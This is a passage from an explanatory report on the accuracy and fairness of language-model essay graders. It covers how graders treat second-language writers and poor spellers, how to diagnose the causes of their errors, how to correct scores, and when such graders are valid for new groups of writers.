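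The amount of work left to people varies widely. Sun and colleagues used known patterns of misreading to find problem solutions, and in their case study only 3.3% of assignments went to a person. Levine and colleagues describe a calculus exam where a method based on the grader's confidence sent 70% of items to people.

Any such rule can miss answers that the grader marks wrongly but confidently. Schneider and colleagues warn that if teachers recheck only the answers a model flags, the model's biases influence who gets a second look. Teachers should therefore also mark a random sample of unflagged answers, including enough from pupils who write in a dialect or a second language to show whether the rules miss grading errors in their work.

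## Finding out why a group is graded less accurately

A grader may be less accurate for one group because of the human scores, the grader's training or the way it responds to the writing. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, training a grader on more second-language essays will not help much if the problem is that human raters disagree about those essays.

### Six explanations and what they predict

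| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy human scores | The gap shrinks when more raters score each essay | Have new raters score a sample independently |
| Score compression | Writers of equal ability get equal scores, whatever their group | Compare the groups at equal human scores, after correcting for rater noise |
| Too few similar training examples | Adding essays from the group reduces its error more than adding other essays | Train the grader both ways and compare |
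| Unfamiliar spellings | Unusual misspellings affect scores more than common ones that people consider equally serious | Put each kind of misspelling into the same essays |
| Different weight on language and content | Correcting the language changes the grader's score more, or less, than it changes people's | Edit the essay, then have people and the grader score both versions |
| Response to the writer's inferred background | The score changes when only the apparent background does | Score the same essay with different descriptions of the writer |

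Several of these can be true at once. Noise and compression are worth checking first because this requires only some extra human scores. Even one careful rater can be inconsistent. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* describes an assessor who accidentally marked the same essay twice, four days apart. The two sets of marks matched on five criteria and differed by a point on the other four.

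The effect of training examples is easiest to test in a fine-tuned grader. A developer could train one version with 200 additional essays from the group and another with 200 additional essays from other writers. If both versions improve equally, the grader simply needed more data. With a commercial model, a school can change the example essays in the prompt but not the text the company used for training.

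A grader may give poor spellers lower scores because it doesn't recognise their misspelled words or because it gives spelling too much weight. Comparing common and rare misspellings can help distinguish these causes. Most models have probably been trained on many examples of "becuase", but few will have been trained on "anctiqued" for "questioned". If a grader marks down both equally, it is probably penalising misspelling in general. If only the rarer kind lowers the score, the grader may be misreading the text, which would fit Hardy's tokenizer explanation.

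### What GPT-4o inferred about writers' first language

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (April 2025), Yang and colleagues studied the last explanation. They used 5,592 essays on six topics from PERSUADE 2.0, including 561 by non-native speakers of English. In one session, GPT-4o labelled each writer as native, non-native or uncertain. In a separate session, it scored the essay from 1 to 6, using the rubric and three scored examples. A third prompt asked for the writer's gender. The researchers ran each prompt in five wordings, then took the most common label and the average score.

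On every essay topic, GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's first language for at least 97% of essays, but about the writer's gender for no more than 14%. Its reported accuracy on first language ranged from 75% to 87%. These accuracy figures are consistent with the study's F1 scores only if "accuracy" means the average of the percentage of native writers labelled correctly and the percentage of non-native writers labelled correctly.

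On that reading, GPT-4o correctly identified about 22 of the 26 non-native writers on the summer projects topic, but it also labelled about 93 native writers as non-native, so roughly four in five of the writers it labelled non-native were native speakers. A program that always answered "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o on five of the six topics, though it would never have identified a non-native writer. GPT-4o did better on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It labelled about 86% of each group correctly.

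Yang and colleagues then compared scoring errors for native and non-native writers, separating essays where GPT-4o had correctly inferred the writer's first language from those where it was wrong or uncertain. Where it was correct, the mean absolute error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers. Among these essays, first language explained 2.0% of the variation in squared error and 5.5% of the variation in signed error, or 9.3% after controlling for the human score. Where GPT-4o was wrong or uncertain, the mean absolute error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers, and first language did not explain a significant share of the variation on any of the three measures.

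These results are hard to interpret because they pool all six topics. Two-thirds of the non-native writers' essays were about distance learning, and GPT-4o's average signed error was largest on that topic for native writers too. Among correctly labelled writers, the average signed error was 0.29 for native speakers and 0.71 for non-native speakers. More than half of that gap would appear even if GPT-4o had treated the two groups identically within each topic.

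The pattern also varies within topics. On at least four of the six topics, the gap in absolute error was larger where GPT-4o had inferred the writer's first language incorrectly. Some of those comparisons involve very few people. For example, GPT-4o mislabelled only about four non-native writers on the summer projects topic.

### Did the inference cause the error?

The study's main evidence for a link is a regression in which the effect of a correct inference differs between native and non-native writers. Yang and colleagues interpret the coefficient for that difference (+0.50) to mean that scoring errors increase when GPT-4o correctly identifies a writer as non-native.

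However, the regression appears to use signed error, since some of its estimated average errors are negative, which is impossible for absolute or squared error. A positive coefficient therefore shows that errors shifted in one direction, not that they grew. The shift is towards generosity if the researchers subtracted the human score from GPT-4o's, and towards harshness if they did the reverse. The 0.21-point gap in absolute error is better evidence of larger errors, but it has the problem with topics described above.

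The regression coefficients can also be used to calculate the average signed error for each label GPT-4o gave. The table shows this for distance learning, which has by far the most non-native writers. GPT-4o was uncertain about only 0.2% of these essays, so when its inference was incorrect, it had almost always chosen the opposite label.

| Writer | GPT-4o's label: native | GPT-4o's label: non-native |
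|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The error was 0.3 to 0.4 of a point higher for essays that GPT-4o labelled non-native, whether or not the writer was a native speaker. Among essays with the same label, the error was slightly lower for actual non-native speakers. On this topic, the error therefore depended more on how an essay read than on the writer's first language.

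There are two possible explanations for that. GPT-4o may have inferred a background from the writing and adjusted the score. Or the same features, such as grammatical errors, may have led it both to choose the label and to misjudge the essay. GPT-4o labelled and scored the essays in separate sessions, so it could not see its earlier label when it scored. It could have made the same inference again without stating it, but nothing in the study shows that it did.

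Essays that GPT-4o labelled non-native may also have been weaker. Compression would then change their signed error even if GPT-4o didn't respond to the writer's background. Compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a difference remained after the researchers controlled for the human score. For essays on distance learning, first language still explained 9.3% of the variation in signed error among correctly labelled writers and 5.1% among the others. But the remaining difference could also come from noise in the human scores or from a grader that gives language more weight than the raters did.

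### How much weight language gets

*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a conference paper from April 2026, examines that weighting. It compares scores from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with human raters' scores on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The researchers measured 16 features of each essay and estimated how strongly each feature was related to the two sets of scores.

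Overall, the scores were highly consistent. But Qwen gave more weight than the human raters did to grammatical accuracy, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters tolerated small errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation. In Qwen's scores, complex vocabulary could also make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling.

If Qwen weighs weak essays in the same way, a student with good ideas, simple words and many mistakes would lose out. The study is weaker evidence about that student, because the preference was strongest at the top of the scale. It also shows only a correlation, since students who use advanced vocabulary may also argue better in ways that the 16 features do not capture. The human graders' weights are not necessarily right either, since few rubrics award marks for visual presentation.

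Changing an essay gives stronger evidence of what affects its score. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) altered 1,100 TOEFL11 essays in several ways and had models score the original and altered versions from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change in score for three prompted models and for BERT, which the researchers fine-tuned.

| Change to the essay | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | BERT |
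|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.92 | +0.64 | +0.64 | +1.03 |
| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Use more complex words and sentences | +0.66 | +0.27 | +1.19 | +0.42 |
| Shuffle all the sentences | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.01 |

Shuffling an essay's sentences, which should ruin most arguments, lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score about a third as much as the misspellings did. BERT's score barely changed, although BERT agreed with human scores better than the prompted models did. High agreement with human scores therefore does not show that a grader scores essays for the right reasons.

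These results cannot show whether the models gave language too much weight, because TOEFL raters are also supposed to lower scores for language errors and no human rescored the altered essays. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

### What happens inside the model

A rubric with separate criteria is meant to keep language and content apart. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether that separation exists inside 25 downloadable models as they score essays. It uses 75 human-scored answers from BESTEP, the Taiwanese test for college students.

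The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave a score. They first checked whether a simple statistical model could predict the human score from these activations. On average, it explained 77% of the variation in human scores for full essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the quality of longer answers.

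To look for the separate criteria, Huang and colleagues took 26 high-scoring answers and had Llama 3.3 70B make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar or cohesion. Two trained raters identified the intended criterion for every altered answer. The researchers then used the average difference in activations between the original and altered answers as a "direction" for each criterion. In the two longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct.

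The researchers then added a direction to a model's activations while it scored an altered answer. If the model applied the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with poor grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction did. But across all the comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 of a point more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the total effect.

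Five of the six directions raised scores, and the one for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. The sixth, for the relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect. These models seem to have had something closer to one general control over the score than six separate ones. Listing spelling and argument as separate criteria in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will judge them separately.

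The evidence is limited because the models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, but the large commercial models that most schools would use may work differently.

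Human raters may also fail to judge each criterion separately. Testing specialists call it a halo effect when an overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured it as the correlation between criterion scores that real differences in ability do not explain. On ASAP Task 7, the median for the models was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On Task 8, the figures were 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters. The results changed a lot with the method of calculation, so they do not show that models are better than people at judging criteria separately.

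### The edit test

An edit test compares how people and a grader respond to the same change. A school that suspects its grader of being too harsh on poor spellers could run one as follows:

1. Choose about 40 weak essays with many spelling mistakes.
2. Make a copy of each essay and correct only the spelling.
3. Have at least two people score every version, without letting anyone see both versions of the same essay.
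4. Have the grader score every version several times, in a fresh conversation each time, and average the results.
5. Subtract the change in the human scores from the change in the grader's scores.

In symbols, with M for the grader's score and H for the human score:

excess change = (M corrected − M original) − (H corrected − H original)

This equals the grader's signed error on the corrected essays minus its signed error on the originals. The table uses invented numbers to show how three graders might perform on a scale from 1 to 6.

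| Scorer | Original | Spelling corrected | Change | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 | – |
| Grader A | 1.9 | 2.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Grader B | 1.9 | 2.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Grader C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Graders A and B both scored the original essays half a point too low. Correcting the spelling removed Grader A's error, so the error came from how it responded to spelling. Grader B still scored the corrected essays half a point too low, so the school needs to look for another cause. Grader C scored the originals too high, mostly because it ignored the spelling and the raters didn't.

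Human graders have to score both the original and the corrected version, because correcting the spelling may change their scores too. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, gave 51 trainee teachers four essays by second-language pupils. Each essay had two versions, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. The average overall score fell from 3.99 to 3.32 on a six-level scale with more errors.

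Some of that drop is legitimate, since spelling is part of overall quality. But the trainees also gave lower scores for the support of arguments (2.64 instead of 2.84 on a four-level scale) and for vocabulary (2.31 instead of 2.74), even though the arguments and word choice were the same in both versions. In an edit test, asking raters to score content and spelling separately helps to reveal this bias.

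The original essays need new human scores even if they already have some. If a school picked the essays because of their low scores, comparing those scores with new ones for the corrected copies would exaggerate the effect of spelling, because of regression to the mean.

It is also easy to correct too much. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to correct only the errors in a pupil's essay about opening a shop. It also changed "get money" to "earn money", which improves the style. Someone should compare each corrected essay with the original and undo such changes.

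A single essay proves little, because both people and models grade inconsistently. Suppose the excess change for Grader A varied between essays with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 40 essays, the 95% confidence interval around a mean of +0.5 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, but with 10 essays it would include zero.

Compression can hide excess weight on spelling. If people raise their scores by 0.3 for corrected spelling, a grader that halves every score difference should raise its own by 0.15. If it raises them by 0.3, as Grader B did, it may be giving spelling twice the weight that people do, relative to everything else. A second edit, such as adding a good supporting example to each essay, can check this. If that edit raises human scores by 0.6 and Grader B's by 0.3, people respond twice as strongly to the example as to spelling, while Grader B responds equally to both.

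### Separating spelling from background

Correcting the spelling may also remove a clue to who wrote the essay. If Grader A took spelling mistakes as a sign of a second-language writer and lowered the score for that reason, the edit test would give the same result. A researcher can separate these two explanations by changing the spelling and the description of the writer independently.

*Influence of Social-Class Information and Spelling Mistakes on Judgment of Essays* describes an experiment of this kind with human graders. The researchers had 244 student teachers assess an essay, and varied the number of spelling mistakes and the pupil's stated social class. The student teachers judged the essay lower when it had many mistakes, and also when they were told the pupil came from a lower class.

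A description of the pupil can change the score a language model gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a test in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same piece of writing with different profiles of an eighth-grader. The scores changed with the pupil's stated race, social background and type of school.

Testing whether a writer's first language affects the score would take four versions of each essay: with and without the spelling mistakes, and with the writer described as a native or a non-native speaker. If only the spelling changes the score, the grader is probably responding to the language. If the description changes it, the grader can respond to background, but it may not do so when nobody describes the writer, which is how most schools would use it. A fifth version, with the mistakes but no description, would help. If the grader scores it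 like the same text labelled non-native, and clearly lower than the same text labelled native, it may be inferring the writer's background from the text.

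## Reducing the error

A school that uses a commercial model can change the prompt or adjust the scores afterwards, but only a developer who trains a grader can change its training essays. To tell whether a remedy reduced the error, both need human-scored essays from the affected group that they didn't use to develop it.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a few scored essays by the affected writers to the prompt. Better prompts, including sample essays, brought large gains on the third- and fourth-grade essays that Huang and Wilson studied. But *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* found no clear advantage from examples when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored TOEFL essays. Neither study shows whether examples from the affected group work better than examples from other writers. A school could test this by scoring the same essays with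 each set of examples.

Instructions about the score distribution reduce error less reliably. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology assignments from three UK universities, marked from 0 to 100. Telling the models how often each grade usually occurs reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT. Adding a warning that language models tend to give marks too close to the middle of the scale helped none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate.

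### Subtracting a constant error

If a grader is too harsh or too generous by about the same amount on every essay, a school can estimate that amount and remove it:

corrected score = machine score − mean signed error

Kucia and colleagues recommend this approach and estimate how many human-scored essays it takes to detect such an offset. They started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the mean error excluded zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on five-point scales. The ranges cover two prompts, and those for sample size also cover two parts of each collection.

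| Trait | Essays | Mean signed error | Sample needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | ELLIPSE | −1.04 to −0.95 | 5 |
| Vocabulary | ELLIPSE | −0.67 to −0.55 | 5–10 |
| Language | DREsS | −0.62 to −0.50 | 5–20 |
| Cohesion | ELLIPSE | −0.55 to −0.12 | 5–85 |
| Organization | DREsS | −0.40 to −0.24 | 15–525 |
| Content | DREsS | +0.02 to +0.18 | 95 to more than 6,508 |

Language traits needed far fewer essays than the higher-order traits of organization and content, mainly because their offsets were larger. Failing to find an offset of 0.02 in 6,508 essays matters little, since correcting it would change almost nothing.

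The smallest figures are optimistic because checking after every five essays makes a chance positive result more likely, and a confidence interval based on five essays is usually too narrow. Measuring an offset well also takes more essays than detecting it. The published results imply that the errors in Llama's grammar scores had a standard deviation of about 0.63 around their mean. With five essays, the estimated offset could easily be wrong by half a point. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take about 150 essays.

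Kucia and colleagues did not correct for the offset, but if the grammar errors follow a bell curve, doing so would cut the mean absolute error from about 1.06 points to 0.5.

Corsi and colleagues estimated each model's offset on 153 assignments and tested a correction for it on 608 others. Adding 3.9 marks to all of Claude's scores reduced its mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71. GPT improved less, and Gemini, which had little offset, did not reliably improve.

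This correction adds marks to every assignment, which makes grades more accurate for the average student but less accurate for the weakest. The models marked too low overall, but on assignments that humans had marked below 50, their marks were already too high by an average of 11.6.

Subtracting the mean error does nothing about score compression. Take the compressed grader from the section on weak writing:

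machine score = 1.5 + 0.5 × true score

If the average true score is 3, the average machine score is also 3 and the mean error is zero. Subtracting the mean error therefore changes nothing, so an essay worth 1 still gets a 2 and an essay worth 5 gets a 4.

### Stretching the scores

Rescaling reverses the compression by solving the same equation for the true score:

corrected score = (machine score − 1.5) / 0.5 = 2 × machine score − 3

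An essay that got a 2 now gets a 1, and one that got a 4 now gets a 5. But real graders also make random errors, and rescaling doubles those too, so a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 before the correction has one of 0.8 afterwards.

The table combines both kinds of error, using the square root of the mean squared error at each true score.

| True score | Typical error before rescaling | Typical error after rescaling |
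|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Rescaling makes scores more accurate only for essays more than about 1.4 points from the middle. It improves accuracy for the weakest writers but reduces it for most others.

Rescaling can also raise QWK while making the average error worse, so a developer who looked only at QWK would miss the larger error. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, rescaling raises this grader's QWK from 0.71 to 0.76, but its mean squared error rises from 0.41 to 0.64. Corsi and colleagues found the same conflict when they stretched Claude's marks to match the human spread, on top of correcting the offset. QWK rose from 0.459 to 0.491, but the mean absolute error rose from 6.71 to 7.58.

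Stretching the scores less avoids this but achieves less. In the example, the straight-line correction with the lowest mean squared error multiplies each score's distance from 3 by 1.22. It reduces the error only from 0.41 to 0.39 and leaves most of the compression in place.

Reducing the random error before stretching the scores would help. Averaging several runs of the same model reduces this error only if the runs differ. When Corsi and colleagues had the three models mark 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed. Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably beat the best single model either, because all three tended to make the same mistakes.

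Noise in the human scores also makes the fitted slope too shallow. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.8, a line fitted to the machine scores against them would have a slope of about 0.4 instead of 0.5. A school that used this slope would multiply differences by 2.5 instead of 2 and so exaggerate them. Scores from a second rater make it possible to correct the slope.

Rescaling also can't restore distinctions that a grader has rounded away. If the grader gives only whole points, the corrected scores can only be 1, 3 or 5.

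The compression may not be linear. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a more flexible method that matches scores by rank. For example, the essay at the tenth percentile of machine scores gets the human score at the tenth percentile. This produces a realistic spread of scores but does not correct errors in the machine's ranking of writers.

Flexible corrections need more human scores than linear ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared the two on a general judging task. With 100 human scores, the linear method reproduced the human score distribution about twice as well. With 1,500, the flexible method did better on every measure. A school with a few dozen scored essays should therefore use a simple correction, if any.

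### Corrections based on group membership

A school could also estimate a separate offset for each group. This removes each group's average error, but it can give different scores to identical answers.

Suppose a school corrects the compressed grader's half-point errors for two groups whose true scores average 2 and 4. It subtracts half a point from every score in the first group and adds half a point to every score in the second, which makes both averages correct. But before the correction, an essay worth 4 got 3.5 in either group. It now gets 4 in the second group and 3 in the first, so the correction has doubled the error for a strong writer in the weaker group.

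A group correction is easier to defend when the grader responds to something typical of the group's writing, but it is still crude. A fluent second-language writer whose essay has none of the features the grader penalises would get extra points for no reason. If the correction applied to English language learners in a US school, a pupil's scores would also change on the day the school reclassified them as proficient.

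Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, call equal treatment of both groups and individuals crucial for fair assessment. By that standard, a school should use group membership to test a grader but not to set a pupil's score. Correcting for group membership is more reasonable in statistics that don't affect any individual's score, such as a district's estimate of the average gap between language learners and other pupils.

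### More balanced training data

Changing the training data avoids this problem. The developer uses group membership to choose the training answers, but the finished grader gives the same score to the same text no matter who wrote it.

Guo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025), using answers to 21 grade 8 science questions from California's state test, scored from 0 to 2. For each question, they fine-tuned BERT on four training sets of the same size: the natural mix, with about 15% of answers from English language learners; an equal mix; learners only; and other pupils only. Some questions had about 30,000 answers from learners, some about 1,000 and some about 200.

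The table shows the median accuracy for each mix and the median gap between the average scores of other pupils and learners.

| Training answers | Accuracy: 30,000 | Accuracy: 1,000 | Accuracy: 200 | Score gap: 30,000 | Score gap: 1,000 | Score gap: 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | – | – | – | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Natural mix | 93% | 82% | 76% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Equal mix | 93% | 87% | 76% | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
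| Learners only | 92% | 80% | 54% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Other pupils only | 93% | 82% | 74% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

With 30,000 learner answers, the mix made almost no difference. With about 200, the equal-mix grader was as accurate overall as the natural-mix grader, but its score gap between the two groups was about a quarter smaller than the gap in the human scores. The learners-only grader was much less accurate, and its gap was about 70% smaller than the human one. On at least one question, it gave both groups the same average score, which would also happen if a grader gave every answer the same score.

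The evidence from Guo and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that bias is not a concern with about 1,000 or more learner answers. They measured accuracy on all pupils together, so if a grader became 10 percentage points less accurate on learners, who were about 15% of the test answers, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. The group with about 1,000 learner answers also had only five questions, too few for the test of the score gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, whatever the results.

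The experiment also replaced other pupils' answers with learners' answers to keep the training sets the same size. A developer would usually add the new answers and keep the old ones. The results show that balancing the training set can do harm when data is scarce, but they don't show the effect of adding 200 learner answers to the existing data.

An earlier study of German pupils' essays, *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring* (Schaller, Ding and colleagues, 2024), found that graders trained only on pupils with higher cognitive ability, or only on those with lower, showed no bias but were very inaccurate on pupils outside the training group. A grader can show no bias towards a group when its overly harsh and overly generous scores balance out, even if many of the individual scores are wrong.

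Even if half the training essays come from second-language writers, almost none of those essays may be at the top or bottom of the scale. Liu, Lu and Qi found that rare score levels and test essays unlike the training essays reduce accuracy, so a developer needs essays from the affected group at every score level, written for tasks like those the grader will be used on.

Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025), in *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write explanations for essays from ASAP Task 6, then scored the explanations instead of the essays. Scoring the explanations was worse overall but more accurate for essays with a score of 0, which were rare in the data. The method might therefore suit a test meant mainly to find the weakest essays.

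### Synthetic essays

When there are too few real essays to train a scoring model, a developer can have a language model write more. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, tested this at ETS with seven essay topics from PERSUADE 2.0. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the topic, a description of each score level and five sample essays by pupils, and had the models write new essays for every level from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTa, on pupils' essays alone or on a mix of real and synthetic ones.

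Adding GPT-4's essays to all the available pupils' essays raised QWK on five of the seven topics, but the average gain was less than 0.01. Adding GPT-4o's essays raised it on only one topic and lowered it from 0.77 to 0.61 on another.

Adding essays written by GPT-4 to a small set of pupils' essays, about 180 to 290 per topic, lowered QWK by about 0.01 on average, even though synthetic essays should be most useful when there are few real ones. Using all the pupils' essays instead, about 900 to 1,450 per topic, raised QWK by about 0.05.

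The results for small groups are more encouraging. The graders trained only on pupils' essays tended to overrate Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, and adding synthetic essays reduced that error. For the driverless cars topic, it fell from more than 0.2 of a standard deviation to about 0.1. Each topic had only 15 to 43 test essays from this group, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the error fell on all seven topics. The study did not report results for English language learners.

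It isn't clear why the synthetic essays helped, since they did not imitate any particular group. They may have helped by making rare scores more common. Few pupils' essays had scored 1, 5 or 6, but Zhang and colleagues added roughly equal numbers of synthetic essays at every level, although they write that their method preserved the original score distribution.

The synthetic essays may also have had the wrong scores. No human rated them, so their labels were the scores they were written to earn. Graders trained on pupils' essays agreed poorly with the labels on GPT-4's essays, with a QWK between 0.19 and 0.70. The instructions for the weakest essays asked for random typing and spelling mistakes, while children often misspell words by sound. A grader could learn to recognise weak writing generated by a language model and still misjudge weak writing by children. Before using synthetic essays,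 a developer should have people score a sample from each level and discard those that miss their target score.

### Choosing which answers people score

Human scoring costs more per answer than any of these corrections, but it can fix errors they leave behind. Few schools can pay people to score every answer, so it matters which answers people score.

Sending only low machine scores to people, as a way to protect weak writers, misses the weak work that the grader overrated. The compressed grader gives essays worth 1 an average score of 2. If its random error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the school reviews scores of 1.5 or less, people will see only about one in nine of these essays. Zhang and colleagues describe a real essay, on driverless cars, that a human scored 1 and the grader scored 3.

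In Gayed's TOEFL results, Gemma put 1,034 essays in the low band. If people rescored all of them, they could correct the 268 that belonged in a higher band. They would see none of the 564 essays that belonged in the low band but that Gemma had placed higher. Rescoring a random 1,034 of the 12,100 essays would turn up about 230 misplaced essays, including about 48 of those 564. Those 48 are a small share, but they would show roughly how common this error was.

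The table compares the main options.

| Answers sent to people | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low machine scores | Correcting harsh scores | Misses overrated weak work |
| Scores just above a cutoff | Finding weak writers who narrowly missed extra help | Misses large overratings |
| Low-confidence scores | Finding unusual or difficult answers | Misses confident mistakes |
| A random share | Measuring error across all writers | Corrects few individual scores |

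A confidence rule works only if confidence is related to accuracy. Corsi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its marks and found the answers uninformative. Agreement between models was no better a guide, since the three models agreed most closely on assignments from Manchester Metropolitan University, where they were least accurate.

A better method uses human-scored essays to estimate the range of scores each new essay might deserve. If the range contains only one score, the grader's score stands, and if it contains several, the essay can go to a person. *Beyond the Score* tested this with several fine-tuned language models. On ASAP, Llama's ranges averaged about 2.7 of the 11 possible scores and were narrower than Qwen's. The study estimates that, at the same error rate, using Llama would send nearly 20% fewer essays to people than using Qwen.

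A method that works for writers as a whole may not work for each group. Suppose one group wrote a tenth of the essays. If the score ranges include the human score for 72% of that group's essays and 92% of the rest, the overall figure is still 90%. A school should check the figure for each group before relying on the ranges.

Texas uses several rules to choose which answers people score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers about 9.7 million answers to reading and language arts tests. People scored about 28% of them, and their scores always replaced those from the automated scoring engine, which is not a general language model like ChatGPT. These answers included a random 10%, the 10% or so with the lowest engine confidence, and answers with unusual features. The engine did poorly on the low-confidence answers, so that rule does find answers that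 are hard for it to score. The state also uses the random sample to retrain the engine during the testing period.

Two of the rules need care with young or weak writers. One gives a zero to any essay of fewer than nine words, without a human check. The other sends human raters the answers that the engine flags for words outside its vocabulary. The agency is considering dropping this second rule because the raters agreed so closely with the engine on those answers, but it should first check that the agreement also holds for third-graders and poor spellers.

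Appeals are another way to get a human score. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Dallas's school district sent more than 5,000 tests for rescoring and that human raters raised about a third of the scores. The district chose which tests to send, and a second human rater often disagrees with the first, so this result does not show that a third of all Texas scores were too low. Appeals also do little for weak writers whose scores are too high, since their families and schools have no obvious reason to complain.

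For a school worried about one group, it is probably most useful to check a random sample, extra answers from that group, and every answer close to an important cutoff. A 10% random sample of 1,000 essays would include only about five from a group of 50 writers. Scoring all 50 would take about 45 more readings and show far more about how the grader scores that group.

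## Deciding whether a grader can be used on new writers

Whether a grader is good enough for a school's own pupils depends on how the school plans to use the scores, as well as on the size and causes of the grader's errors.

### From an answer to a decision

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main US guide to testing, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The three professional associations that published it in 2014 (AERA, APA and NCME) object to the phrase "the validity of the test" because the same scores can be valid for one use and not for another.

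Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validation as an argument in which every step needs its own support. The table applies his four steps to an invented case, where a college wants to use a grader that its developers tested on undergraduates to place newly arrived adult learners in English classes.

| Step | Claim | How it could fail for the new writers |
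|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects the quality of this essay | The grader overrates short, simple essays, which few undergraduates wrote |
| Generalisation | The writer would get a similar score on another topic | Some learners know the topic well and others have never met it |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects how well the person writes outside the test | Learners who rarely type write less on a keyboard than on paper |
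| Decision | People with this score belong in this class | The college set the cutoff with undergraduates in mind |

Most research on language-model graders examines only how they score writing. Scores may become less accurate when the writers change, and those errors affect the decisions based on them. Even accurate scores can lead to bad decisions. For example, a native speaker with dyslexia and a beginner in English might both deserve a 2, but a class in basic English grammar would probably help only the beginner.

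According to AERA, APA and NCME, strong evidence for one step does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. They expect the developer to supply evidence and the user to judge whether it applies locally. A user who wants to use the scores in a way the developer's evidence doesn't support has to provide new evidence. A school that prompts a general chatbot to mark essays is usually in that position.

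A change of writers can also make it hard to tell whether low scores are the grader's fault. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reports that roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the state's English II exam got a zero in fall 2023, under automated scoring. In the spring, when people did all the scoring, about a quarter got a zero. State officials replied that many fall test-takers are retaking the exam after falling short. That could explain much of the rise, but finding out how much would require comparing human and machine scores on a random sample of the fall answers.

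### What the 2012 thresholds can settle

Many test providers rely on limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed at ETS:

- **Minimum agreement:** the QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, which corresponds to roughly half the variance in scores.
- **Comparison with people:** that QWK should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, so that replacing a rater with the machine costs little accuracy.
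- **Average difference:** the standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15 overall and 0.10 for any group.

A grader can meet the minimum QWK and still fall too far below the human figure. GPT-4o did so on the third- and fourth-grade essays that Huang and Wilson studied, where its QWK of 0.72 was 0.19 below the human figure of 0.91.

Meeting the minimum QWK is also weak evidence that a grader is accurate enough for a particular decision. In Gayed's TOEFL results, Gemma's QWK for Korean speakers was just above the minimum, but Gemma placed 42% of their high-band essays too low.

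The group limit is hard to apply to a small group. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's true average error for the group is zero. In a trial with 50 essays from the group, its average error would exceed the 0.10 limit by chance about 31% of the time. A biased grader could also pass by chance.

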